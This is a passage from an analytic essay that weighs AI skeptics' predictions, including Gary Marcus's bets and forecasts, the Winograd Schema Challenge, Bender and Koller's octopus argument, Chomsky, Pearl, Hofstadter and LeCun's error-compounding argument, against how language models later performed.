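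A separate bet of Alexander's shows that a clear test can work, but also that a supporter can undermine it by claiming victory too early. In June 2022 he bet a reader known as Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to compose detailed scenes within three years. They agreed on five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The generator had ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if it produced a picture that was correct in every detail for at least three of them. He announced victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen, but readers pointed out errors and he agreed to wait. He won in 2025 with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. To put the key in the raven's mouth and not in the woman's hand, a generator has to get the relations between parts right, which Marcus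 had long considered a weak point of neural networks.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus's most famous article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), is more careful than its title. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He noted that the laws relating a model's size to its performance are observed trends that may not last, and that they describe how well a model predicts words, which he distinguished from comprehension.

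Marcus cited blunders by GPT-3. When he and Davis described someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. He also cited a direct contest, the NetHack Challenge of 2021, in which programs explored a dungeon that the game generates anew each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one. Marcus suspected that the networks did badly because nobody can memorise a dungeon that changes with every game. The contest is better evidence than a list of blunders because it compares the two approaches on the same task and his theory explains the result, but it only covers the networks of 2021.

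LLMs have weakened one of Marcus's four arguments for hybrid systems. He wrote that most of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, and that pure deep learning would have to relearn all of it from scratch, which he considered foolish. But LLMs learn from written language, so they get this knowledge from the recipes and histories themselves.

The title of Marcus's 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was wrong as a forecast that progress would soon stall. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was clearly better than GPT-3 at the kind of reasoning he had criticised. He had given the same warning in 2018, when he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". Neither warning gave a date, so each could still be defended by saying that the wall was a little further off.

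Marcus reviewed the article on its second anniversary in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024) and marked most of its claims "still true". He called it "right on the money" overall and said he would only update the examples and slightly soften the title, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all.

Many of the claims Marcus scored could hardly have turned out false, such as that the field is full of hype, that current systems make stupid errors, and "maybe, but maybe not". The review leaves out his statement that GPT-3 could not reason about the most basic everyday phenomena, as well as the NetHack result, although these were among the article's most specific points about ability. The softened title was less exaggerated but added no testable claim.

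### Scaling, language models and deep learning

In his 2024 review, Marcus mainly defended the article by saying that critics had misread it. He said it was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough. This is a reasonable reading, but it combines three claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

Marcus's narrowest claim, that scaling alone will not produce AGI, has the most support. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he said that comments from industry insiders in November and December 2024 appeared to confirm his prediction that pure scaling of LLMs would eventually run out. In February 2025 he told Fortune readers that the failure of pure scaling to produce AGI was the most underreported story in AI. The laboratories did change course at about that time, putting much more effort into reasoning models, which do not rely on scaling alone.

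His second claim is that LLMs on their own are not the answer to AGI. This claim has become harder to assess because companies now connect their models to search engines, calculators and program interpreters. Marcus counts these combinations as evidence for hybrid systems.

Marcus's 2018 claim and the title of his 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", were about deep learning as a whole. Reasoning models are still deep neural networks, so their success is a success for deep learning, although it is also compatible with his view that scaling alone was not enough. When Marcus cites the end of pure scaling as confirmation of the 2022 article, he uses evidence for a narrow claim about scaling to support a broad claim about deep learning.

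### The yearly forecasts

From 2024 Marcus published annual predictions and scored them afterwards. For 2024 he predicted several models at about the level of GPT-4 but no great leap beyond it, price wars, modest profits, and no solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. At the end of the year he judged these predictions "pretty much right on the money", with the possible exception of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December.

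Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding, let alone at a valuation of over $150 billion. He also acknowledged that AI-generated misinformation had had smaller effects than he feared, and gave himself only partial credit for calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment. These are the kind of admissions Lakatos wanted, but they all concern money and society rather than what networks can do.

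Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. Many of the confident ones carried little risk. For example, few enthusiasts would have denied that copyright lawsuits would continue or that AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce within a year. He took more of a risk in contradicting Elon Musk, who had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus correctly predicted that there would be no AGI that year.

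Marcus listed his most interesting forecast under low confidence. He wrote that models like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, might become very good at tasks for which developers can generate high-quality artificial training data, but improve only slightly on GPT-4 at other tasks. This is more informative than the general remark that models make mistakes, because it gives a reason why they would succeed at some tasks and fail at others.

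OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus called it "underwhelming" and correctly noted that it had not solved hallucinations. Whether it was underwhelming depends on the comparison, since it was a modest step from o3 but a large one from the original GPT-4 of 2023. Marcus had predicted that there might be no leap that the whole field would consider worthy of the name GPT-5, and the disappointed reaction supports him. The reaction is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because OpenAI had already released some of the gains under other names.

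In the same post, he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, without saying which one was wrong. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that humanoid robots for the home would remain "all demo and very little product", and that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble. He expected these forecasts to be less accurate than the previous year's because the field had become more open to new ideas.

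### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results from an unreleased model, which tested the idea that the gains would come where answers can be checked. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) objected that the company had not described the model's design, training or failure rate. He wrote that he did not know whether the system was a real step towards AGI or a clever use of artificial data and Lean (a program that checks formal proofs step by step) that had no value outside mathematics. He named two rival explanations and the information that would help to decide between them, which is more than he had offered Alexander in 2022.

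Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing". He argued that it was not a sign of AGI, for these reasons:

1. Alpöge had guided the work over several months, and Marcus thought that current AI could not have done it alone.
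2. The proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years.
3. Medicine, business and robotics have no such library and no equally reliable way to check an answer.
4. So the result may not carry over to those fields.

He compared it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an impressive special-purpose success that led to little else. He also pointed out that he had predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help mathematics more than other subjects.

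The third point is the strongest. It makes Marcus's position easier to refute than before, because it implies that models should improve much more slowly in fields without automatic checking than in mathematics. The revision is principled but only moderately novel. Many supporters of reasoning models also expected the first large gains in mathematics and programming, since reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can mark the answers. They disagree with Marcus about how much of those gains will carry over to other fields.

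His other objections are weaker. He complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant". *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that people also use for programming and correspondence.

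Marcus's other writing that month was mainly about money. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) pointed out that he had warned since August 2023 of price wars, scarce profits and products too similar for any company to keep a lead. *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) noted that shares in the software company Oracle had fallen about 61 per cent since he declared its deal with OpenAI the peak of the bubble. These claims could be true even if LLMs could do everything a mathematician can, so they do not support his argument about what networks lack.

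### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's most testable commitment dates from 30 December 2024, when Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet him that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, sets the stakes at $2,000 from Marcus if it can and $20,000 from Brundage if it cannot, each to a charity of the other's choice. Both men have promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charities. If the payments did depend on the result, the bet would suit Brundage only if he were at least 91 per cent sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 0.91).

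Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. This agreement matters more than the money, because it prevents Marcus from redefining general intelligence afterwards. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because progress in robot hardware is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to it.

On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". He was criticising Musk for quietly moving a failed forecast from 2025 to 2027. But the bet sets a more generous standard. The judges are to ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built the system. By that standard the count looks higher, although the judges have the final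 say.

| Task | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without inventing anything | Probably close. Models can answer questions about video, but a whole film leaves much room for error. |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably feasible. A whole novel fits into a current model's input. |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Open. The prose is easy, but models still make up details. |
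| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Open. "Almost any" is a demanding condition. |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible, since software can look up every citation. |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Open. Length is no longer the obstacle, but few human programs of that size are free of bugs. |
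| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not met. |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not met. |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Disputed. |
| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably feasible. |

Marcus and Brundage made the proof task easier after Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, raised concerns about it. The original wording covered any proof in the literature. The revised version would require a system to convert all 20 papers chosen by the judges from different areas, each using only results already in formal libraries or close to them. The Riemann proof shows that a model can write and shorten formal mathematics on an enormous scale. Converting someone else's paper is different because the system must fill the gaps the author left for expert readers without changing what the theorem says. It would be surprising if current models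 could do the first and not most of the second, but a system that converted only most of the papers would fail the test. Litt had bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, and he conceded in the summer of 2026, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* recounts.

Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the tasks on the list. The books, the screenplays and the discoveries are three of them, so AI must manage at least one of these even if it manages everything else. Discoveries are his best chance. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics six days after Marcus gave his count of zero.

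That task may still be out of reach because of the word "paradigm-shifting". In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page proof. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more hopeful about OpenAI's October release in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He saw no direct practical use for the results but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them. Nobel committees often wait decades to see what a discovery leads to, but the judges of this bet will have to decide soon after the end of 2027.

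## What became of the claims that models cannot understand language?

Between 2012 and 2023, several well-known critics named language tasks that they thought no machine could do without common sense, a grasp of meaning or a model of causes. Language models have since done nearly all of them. Some critics decided they had chosen a bad test. Others kept their thesis but no longer tie it to a specific task, and two said openly that the new systems had overturned something they believed.

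### The trophy and the suitcase

Ernest Davis, who compiled many of GPT-3's blunders with Marcus, had earlier helped design a replacement for the Turing test. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern complained in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) that conversation rewards jokes and evasion, and they proposed asking a machine what a pronoun refers to instead. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase.

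Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, a program that relies on word order gets one right and the other wrong. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so such a program scores about 50 per cent, while people score about 95 per cent.

The computer scientist Terry Winograd published the original example in 1972. In it, town councillors refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that a program could use any statistical property of those two verbs to work out which group "they" refers to. They expected a system with explicit knowledge about space, time, emotions and society to win, but wrote "so be it" if statistical methods worked better.

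Statistical methods eventually worked better. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58 per cent. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 per cent. Both systems started from a network that had learned to predict missing words in large amounts of text.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including Morgenstern and Marcus, concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but did not measure common sense. One fault was that word associations gave away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, if a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, a machine can guess that "it" is the roof because people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. Other researchers had found that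 scores fell considerably when they corrected for such clues and for lenient marking. The more basic mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to interpret the pronoun, a machine must do so too.

This admission is specific, and it came with suggestions for better tests, such as having a machine answer open-ended questions about a long document or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Kocijan and colleagues also expected AI to have more trouble with concrete events, such as someone knocking a pot off a counter, than with abstract topics. So the revision was principled, but the new claim has held up poorly. LLMs now do both of the suggested tasks routinely, though not perfectly, and can correctly describe what happens to the pot.

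Kocijan and colleagues credited people who had foreseen the problem, including Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In February 2011 he warned Davis by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this narrow type of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. He was right that engineers would succeed without solving the problem as he saw it, but their method was not narrow. GPT-3 scored about 88 per cent in 2020 with no special training on pronouns, and it could also translate, summarise and write verse.

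### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), made their case with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A.

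One day the octopus cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is and cannot help.

The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

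1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
2. The octopus has access only to the expressions.
3. Patterns among expressions show which words occur together but not what the words are about.
4. Therefore the octopus cannot learn meaning, however many messages it reads.
5. People constantly say new things about new situations, so a learner without meaning will sooner or later give itself away.

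Steps 1 to 4 are a philosophical thesis about what meaning is and what it can be learned from. Step 5 is a forecast about behaviour, and someone could accept the thesis but reject the forecast. Bender and Koller asserted both. They wrote that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", but left open whether passing such a test would show intelligence.

Bender and Koller also tried two kinds of problem on GPT-2. When they asked what someone with only a few sticks should do about a bear, its suggestions included punching the bear and then running "faster to the store". They then had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

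That claim failed almost at once. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in May 2020, two months before the conference at which Bender and Koller presented their paper. GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, and it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. Today's models also give sensible advice about bears. Step 5 went wrong because Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. They granted that it would learn a "reflection" of what A and B meant, and they underestimated how much a learner can do with that reflection. (LeCun made a similar argument about learning physics from text.)

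Bender and Koller's paper contained two ways of avoiding refutation before the results came in. They considered programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no example translations. If such programs ever became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they proposed to infer from such a result that accurate translation does not require understanding. If the same inference is made about every task a machine manages, no success can count against the thesis.

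The other defence, that the argument was never meant to cover every model, is narrower and more reasonable. Bender and Koller exempted systems that also learn from photographs, labelled examples or interaction, and they accepted that tests included with computer code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, provide a partial link to meaning. Most current LLMs learn from images, from people's ratings of their answers and from running code, so by these criteria the octopus argument no longer applies to them. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, segyges points out that people still use it to dismiss all LLMs, including those that meet Bender and Koller's own conditions for exemption.

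### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It became famous partly because Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the draft. The paper described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data based on how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the choice of words.

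"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was mostly about the energy that large models use, the prejudices they absorb from the internet, and companies' failure to document their training data. None of these problems depends on whether models understand anything. The phrase "stochastic parrot" does suggest a limit on what models can do, because a parrot repeats what it has heard. Models that prove theorems nobody had proved before are doing more than repeating, even if every step resembles something in their training data.

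Bender has not withdrawn the thesis. In *Stochastic Parrots* (2026), a post looking back on the paper after five years, she still treats understanding as a mapping from language to something outside it, and her 2026 slides repeat the octopus argument with GPT-3 as the example. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026), she told IEEE Spectrum in June that she had meant the phrase "stochastic parrots" as a description of LLMs that generate text, not as an insult or a label for all AI.

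Critics who accuse her of moving the goalposts are only partly right. She still defines meaning as she did in 2020, so this is not monster-barring, but the forecast about what text-only models would fail to do is no longer part of the argument. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* cites "Three plus five equals" as a favourite example of a prediction that skeptics have since retreated from.

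### John is too stubborn to talk to

The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued since the 1950s that children could not learn language from the little they hear without extensive inborn grammatical knowledge. In March 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull used this argument against LLMs in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the *New York Times*. They wrote that such programs have "ineradicable defects" because they find correlations and do not construct explanations.

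Their main linguistic example was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They thought a program might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to other people. "John ate" means that John ate something, so they reasoned that a learner working by analogy would assume that "talk to" with nothing after it means talking to someone.

Readers could check this within minutes. In a MetaFilter thread, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), one reader asked ChatGPT what the sentence means and got the correct reading, that John is unwilling to listen to others. This was one informal test, and Chomsky had used the sentence in his books since the 1980s, so the model's training data may have included an explanation of it. But current LLMs also correctly interpret new sentences with the same structure, such as "Maria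 is too proud to argue with". Chomsky and colleagues had written only that a program "may well" misinterpret the original sentence, but if models get it right, the example no longer illustrates a defect.

Their second example was a falling apple. They wrote that a program might describe or predict the fall, but that intelligence also requires explaining it, for example by saying that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. LLMs also give this explanation. The objection that a model only repeats what physicists have written would apply to most people too.

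Chomsky thinks that inborn grammar makes some conceivable languages impossible for any human community to speak, such as one in which a rule depends on counting words. He and his co-authors wrote that LLMs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, we could learn little from LLMs about how people learn to speak, however well the models write. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small copies of GPT-2 on English and on artificially distorted versions of it. In one version, a verb's ending appeared four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the distorted versions. This difference of degree counts against "equal facility", but it does not show that LLMs learn as children do.

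In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, Aaronson noted with surprise that many experts who were critical of LLMs refused to defend Chomsky's essay. He quoted the linguist Christopher Manning, who was sad to see a former innovator "trying to block exciting new approaches". Chomsky had little opportunity to respond to later models because a severe stroke in June 2023 ended his public work.

### Pearl and the firing squad

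In 2018 Judea Pearl told Quanta Magazine that all the achievements of deep learning amounted to "just curve fitting". He describes causal knowledge as a ladder with three rungs: seeing which things occur together, predicting what an action would cause, and working out what would have happened if things had gone differently. Pearl had proved that data from a lower rung alone cannot answer questions from a higher one. He placed machine learning on the lowest rung.

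Five years later Pearl tried ChatGPT on an example from *The Book of Why*, his book with the journalist Dana Mackenzie. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. The question, which belongs on the top rung, is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. He would not, because the second would still have shot him. ChatGPT first digressed about the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting, and after Pearl had specified that each soldier always obeys and that one bullet is enough to kill, it gave what he called an A+ answer.

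Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had to reconsider his proof because he had not taken into account that text can contain causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder of causation "do not hold anymore" because the data are text.

Pearl's theorem is still true, but he gave up the assumption that LLMs learn only from passive observation. A commenter in *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* objects that Pearl has not changed his framework and has only reinterpreted how machine learning is used so that it fits the framework. That is correct, but it's no criticism by Lakatos's standards, since Pearl openly identified the faulty auxiliary assumption. Wu and Yu similarly conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, while his theory of causation keeps its value.

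Pearl's explanation also fits what other researchers found. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often produced correct causal arguments and beat earlier methods at several tasks. One task was to decide which of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. The models worked from the names of the quantities, whereas the earlier methods had worked from measurements. The models were therefore drawing on what people had written about causes, as Pearl now said.

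Pearl then made new claims that could be proved wrong. He said that ChatGPT still had no causal model and "won't generalize", so it would need prompting from scratch for a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculations. Current LLMs answer questions of this kind about vaccines, fuses or burglar alarms without help. He also said that a program trained by reinforcement learning on chess can't infer anything about a move it has not tried. This was doubtful even then, since programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero had for years chosen strong moves in positions new to them. Pearl might reply that AlphaZero must contain some sort of model to do this, but that would mean a network can acquire one through training.

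### Hofstadter's collapse of belief

Hofstadter based his public criticism on examples. In *The Atlantic* in 2018, he described giving Google Translate a passage about a couple who have two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French uses the same word for "his" and "her" before a given noun, so the program translated the cars as "sa voiture et sa voiture", which lost the contrast. A human translator would have found another way to express it. Hofstadter concluded that the program was processing text without understanding any of it, though he accepted that a machine might in principle understand language one day.

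In *The Economist* in June 2022, Hofstadter described asking GPT-3 nonsensical questions with a colleague. It gave a world record for crossing the English Channel on foot and a date for the second time someone transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt. He called it "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea. Later models usually point out the false assumption in such questions, and some users had already got GPT-3 to do so by telling it beforehand that some of the questions might be nonsense. Its mistakes were therefore weaker evidence about what it knew than Hofstadter supposed.

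A year later he gave an interview, and its main passages appear in the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023). He had once thought anything close to a human mind was hundreds of years away. Now he said some of his "most core beliefs" were collapsing and machines might soon be far more intelligent than people. He said this terrified him and that he thought about it every day.

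Hofstadter also identified the assumption that had failed, which was his belief that deep thinking needs loops, in which a network's activity feeds back into itself. In an LLM, signals travel in one direction only. "That just shows that I'm naive," he said. Commenters on the post suggested that he may have conceded too much. An LLM adds each word it produces to its input before producing the next, so there is a loop, though it passes through the text.

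Hofstadter's reversal was less sudden than it looked, because he had expressed such fears privately since at least 2014. It was also incomplete, because he still thought people should limit their trust in language models even after he gave up his claim about what they could do. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities about it.

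### What the revisions put at risk

Pearl's response was the best of the five by Lakatos's test, even though his new claims failed too. His explanation of why he had been wrong also accounted for results he had not used in forming it. The Winograd researchers also explained their mistake and described what a better test would look like. In both cases a reader can tell what would prove the revised view wrong.

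Hofstadter went further and gave up the belief itself. This took honesty, but it is easy to overrate as evidence about AI. His shock shows that the systems did what his theory had ruled out, but it is weak evidence of what they will do next. His forecast of when machines would surpass people was no more precise than the skepticism it replaced: part of him said five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea.

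Nothing a model writes can now count as evidence against Bender's thesis. That doesn't make the thesis false or dishonest, but nobody can cite it as a reason to expect the next model to fail at something.

### Did behaviour ever settle the question?

Bender's defenders can fairly say that a system's behavior was never enough to decide whether it understands. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, so that he seems fluent to people outside. A year later the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any test that fits within that length just by looking up answers.

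Levesque and colleagues thought Searle's argument was empty, because a system without understanding that could produce such complex behaviour would almost certainly be too large for the universe. This is a good reason to think that no LLM is Block's machine, since there are far too many possible conversations to store. A model that handles new ones must use a more compact method, but that method could still differ from ours. Saying that someone understands a sentence is partly a claim about how they reached their answer, and two systems can reach the same answers in different ways, as when one pupil works out the solutions and another has memorised them. This happened with the Winograd challenge, whose designers were sure that only common sense could produce the right answers and later acknowledged that they were wrong.

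Anyone who accepts this defence, that correct answers do not prove understanding, must also accept that wrong answers do not disprove it. On this view, GPT-2's answer that three plus five is seven was never evidence for the octopus argument. Critics apply a double standard if they cite every mistake as proof that a model lacks understanding but dismiss every success as mere behaviour.

The defence also suggests that better evidence might come from inside the network. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that its internal activity encoded which squares held which player's pieces, and when they altered this encoding, the network changed its moves to suit the altered board. Like the octopus, the network had seen only sequences of symbols, yet it had learned something about the situation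 that produced them.

Bender and Koller could answer that the network still cannot connect its squares to a wooden board on a table. By their definition that is true, and no further experiment on a text-only network would change it. But the Othello result counts against the idea that a learner who sees only symbols can learn only which symbols tend to occur together. That idea made the bear attack seem such a convincing test.

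## What did Yann LeCun predict about language models?

Yann LeCun's skepticism is much narrower than Marcus's. LeCun shared the Turing Award in computing for helping to develop deep learning, and he expects neural networks to eventually surpass people in every field. He objects to autoregressive LLMs, which write one token (a word or word fragment) after another. He argued that such models could never learn simple physical facts from text and that their errors would multiply until long answers became worthless. He was wrong about the first claim and mostly wrong about the second. His own alternative has had some success with video, and the deadline for his boldest forecast is 2028.

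LeCun used to defend language models. According to Marcus, in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, LeCun played down Marcus's criticisms of GPT-2 in 2019, saying that they concerned mathematics, which nobody had trained the model to do. LeCun had also long championed self-supervised learning, in which a model trains by prediction, as LLMs do. He considers LLMs an impressive demonstration that this method works, but he doubts that text contains enough to learn from.

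### The object on the table

LeCun gave his best-known example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, and said that even "your GPT 5000" would never learn it. Unlike the octopus argument, which is about whether text can convey meaning, LeCun's claim is that text lacks certain information, so a correct answer from a language model refutes it.

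GPT-4 could give that answer when OpenAI released it in March 2023, fourteen months after the interview. Most of its training data came from September 2021 or earlier, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from LeCun. Training on images does not explain the success either, since Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 learned from text alone and can also answer the question. Current models add that the object may stay behind if you jerk the table hard enough to overcome friction.

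LeCun was probably right that few people state the rule. But people write about waiters carrying trays and diners bumping tables and spilling coffee, and a network that predicts such passages well has to learn the regularity behind them. Fridman made this point in a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), when he suggested that a model could work out how gravity works from enough jokes about broken cups. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about the physical world is "just not present in text".

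He supported this with an estimate in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard:

- An LLM trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Two million optic nerve fibres carry about 10 bytes a second each, which comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much.

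The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can find out. One second of video is nearly identical to the next, while a single sentence can report the result of a year's experiments. LeCun accepted that text is more compressed but answered that repetition helps, because self-supervised learning finds structure only where one part of the data predicts another. That is a reason to expect video to be good training material, but we cannot infer from it which facts are missing from text.

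By 2024 he had also changed his claim about LLMs. He now said they could plan a journey from New York to Paris in as much detail as words allow, if they had trained on similar cases, but could not describe the muscle movements needed to get up from a chair. Few supporters of scaling would disagree about the muscle movements. The condition about similar cases makes the claim hard to test, because almost any correct answer resembles something in the training data. He did not say how different a problem would have to be for a correct answer to count against his claim.

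### Do errors multiply?

In the Harvard lecture LeCun declared autoregressive LLMs "doomed" for a mathematical reason. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If this probability is the same for every token and independent of what came before, the chance of surviving n tokens is 1 − e multiplied by itself n times:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is right 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004 per cent of the time. LeCun wrote on his slide that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He had told Fridman the same month that independence was "a very strong assumption", but he did not mention this on the slide.

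A model is more likely to err on some tokens than on others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a few key tokens, where the model makes a real choice, from the many that grammar and context almost determine. Once a model has written "the capital of France is", it is unlikely to go wrong, and it is even less likely to when finishing a half-written word. If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, accuracy also falls much more slowly. That slower growth is an empirical assumption, and it may not hold for a long calculation in which every line requires a new decision.

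Models can also recover from errors. Suppose that at each token, a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and a model on the wrong track gets back with probability r. As the answer gets longer, the model's chance of being on the right track approaches r/(e + r), where departures and returns balance. The table compares these possibilities using illustrative figures, which nobody has measured in a real model.

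| Assumption | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token carries a 1% risk of a permanent error | 37% | 0.004% |
| Only √n tokens carry that risk and the rest are safe | 90% | 73% |
| Every token carries a 1% risk, but a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of recovering at each token | 91% | 91% |

LeCun's slide shows a tree of correct answers, so he did not assume that there is only one. But this makes it unclear what e measures. If an answer leaves the tree whenever it contains a mistake, it can return, because the model may later correct the mistake. If it leaves only when no continuation could correct the mistake, it can never return, but such errors are rare in a model that checks its output. The argument takes the high error rate from the first definition and the permanence of errors from the second.

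Later theoretical work has kept parts of LeCun's argument. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline in reliability with length, using a measure of error that later tokens cannot reduce. That measure suits a task such as copying out a long number, where a wrong digit stays wrong, but not a proof that the model can revise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) instead models how mistakes left in the text make further mistakes more likely. If c is the strength of this effect and q is the error rate at a clean step, the error rate at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With c = 0.01, the error rate would be 2.7 times as high at step 100 as at the start. The paper does not estimate c from data.

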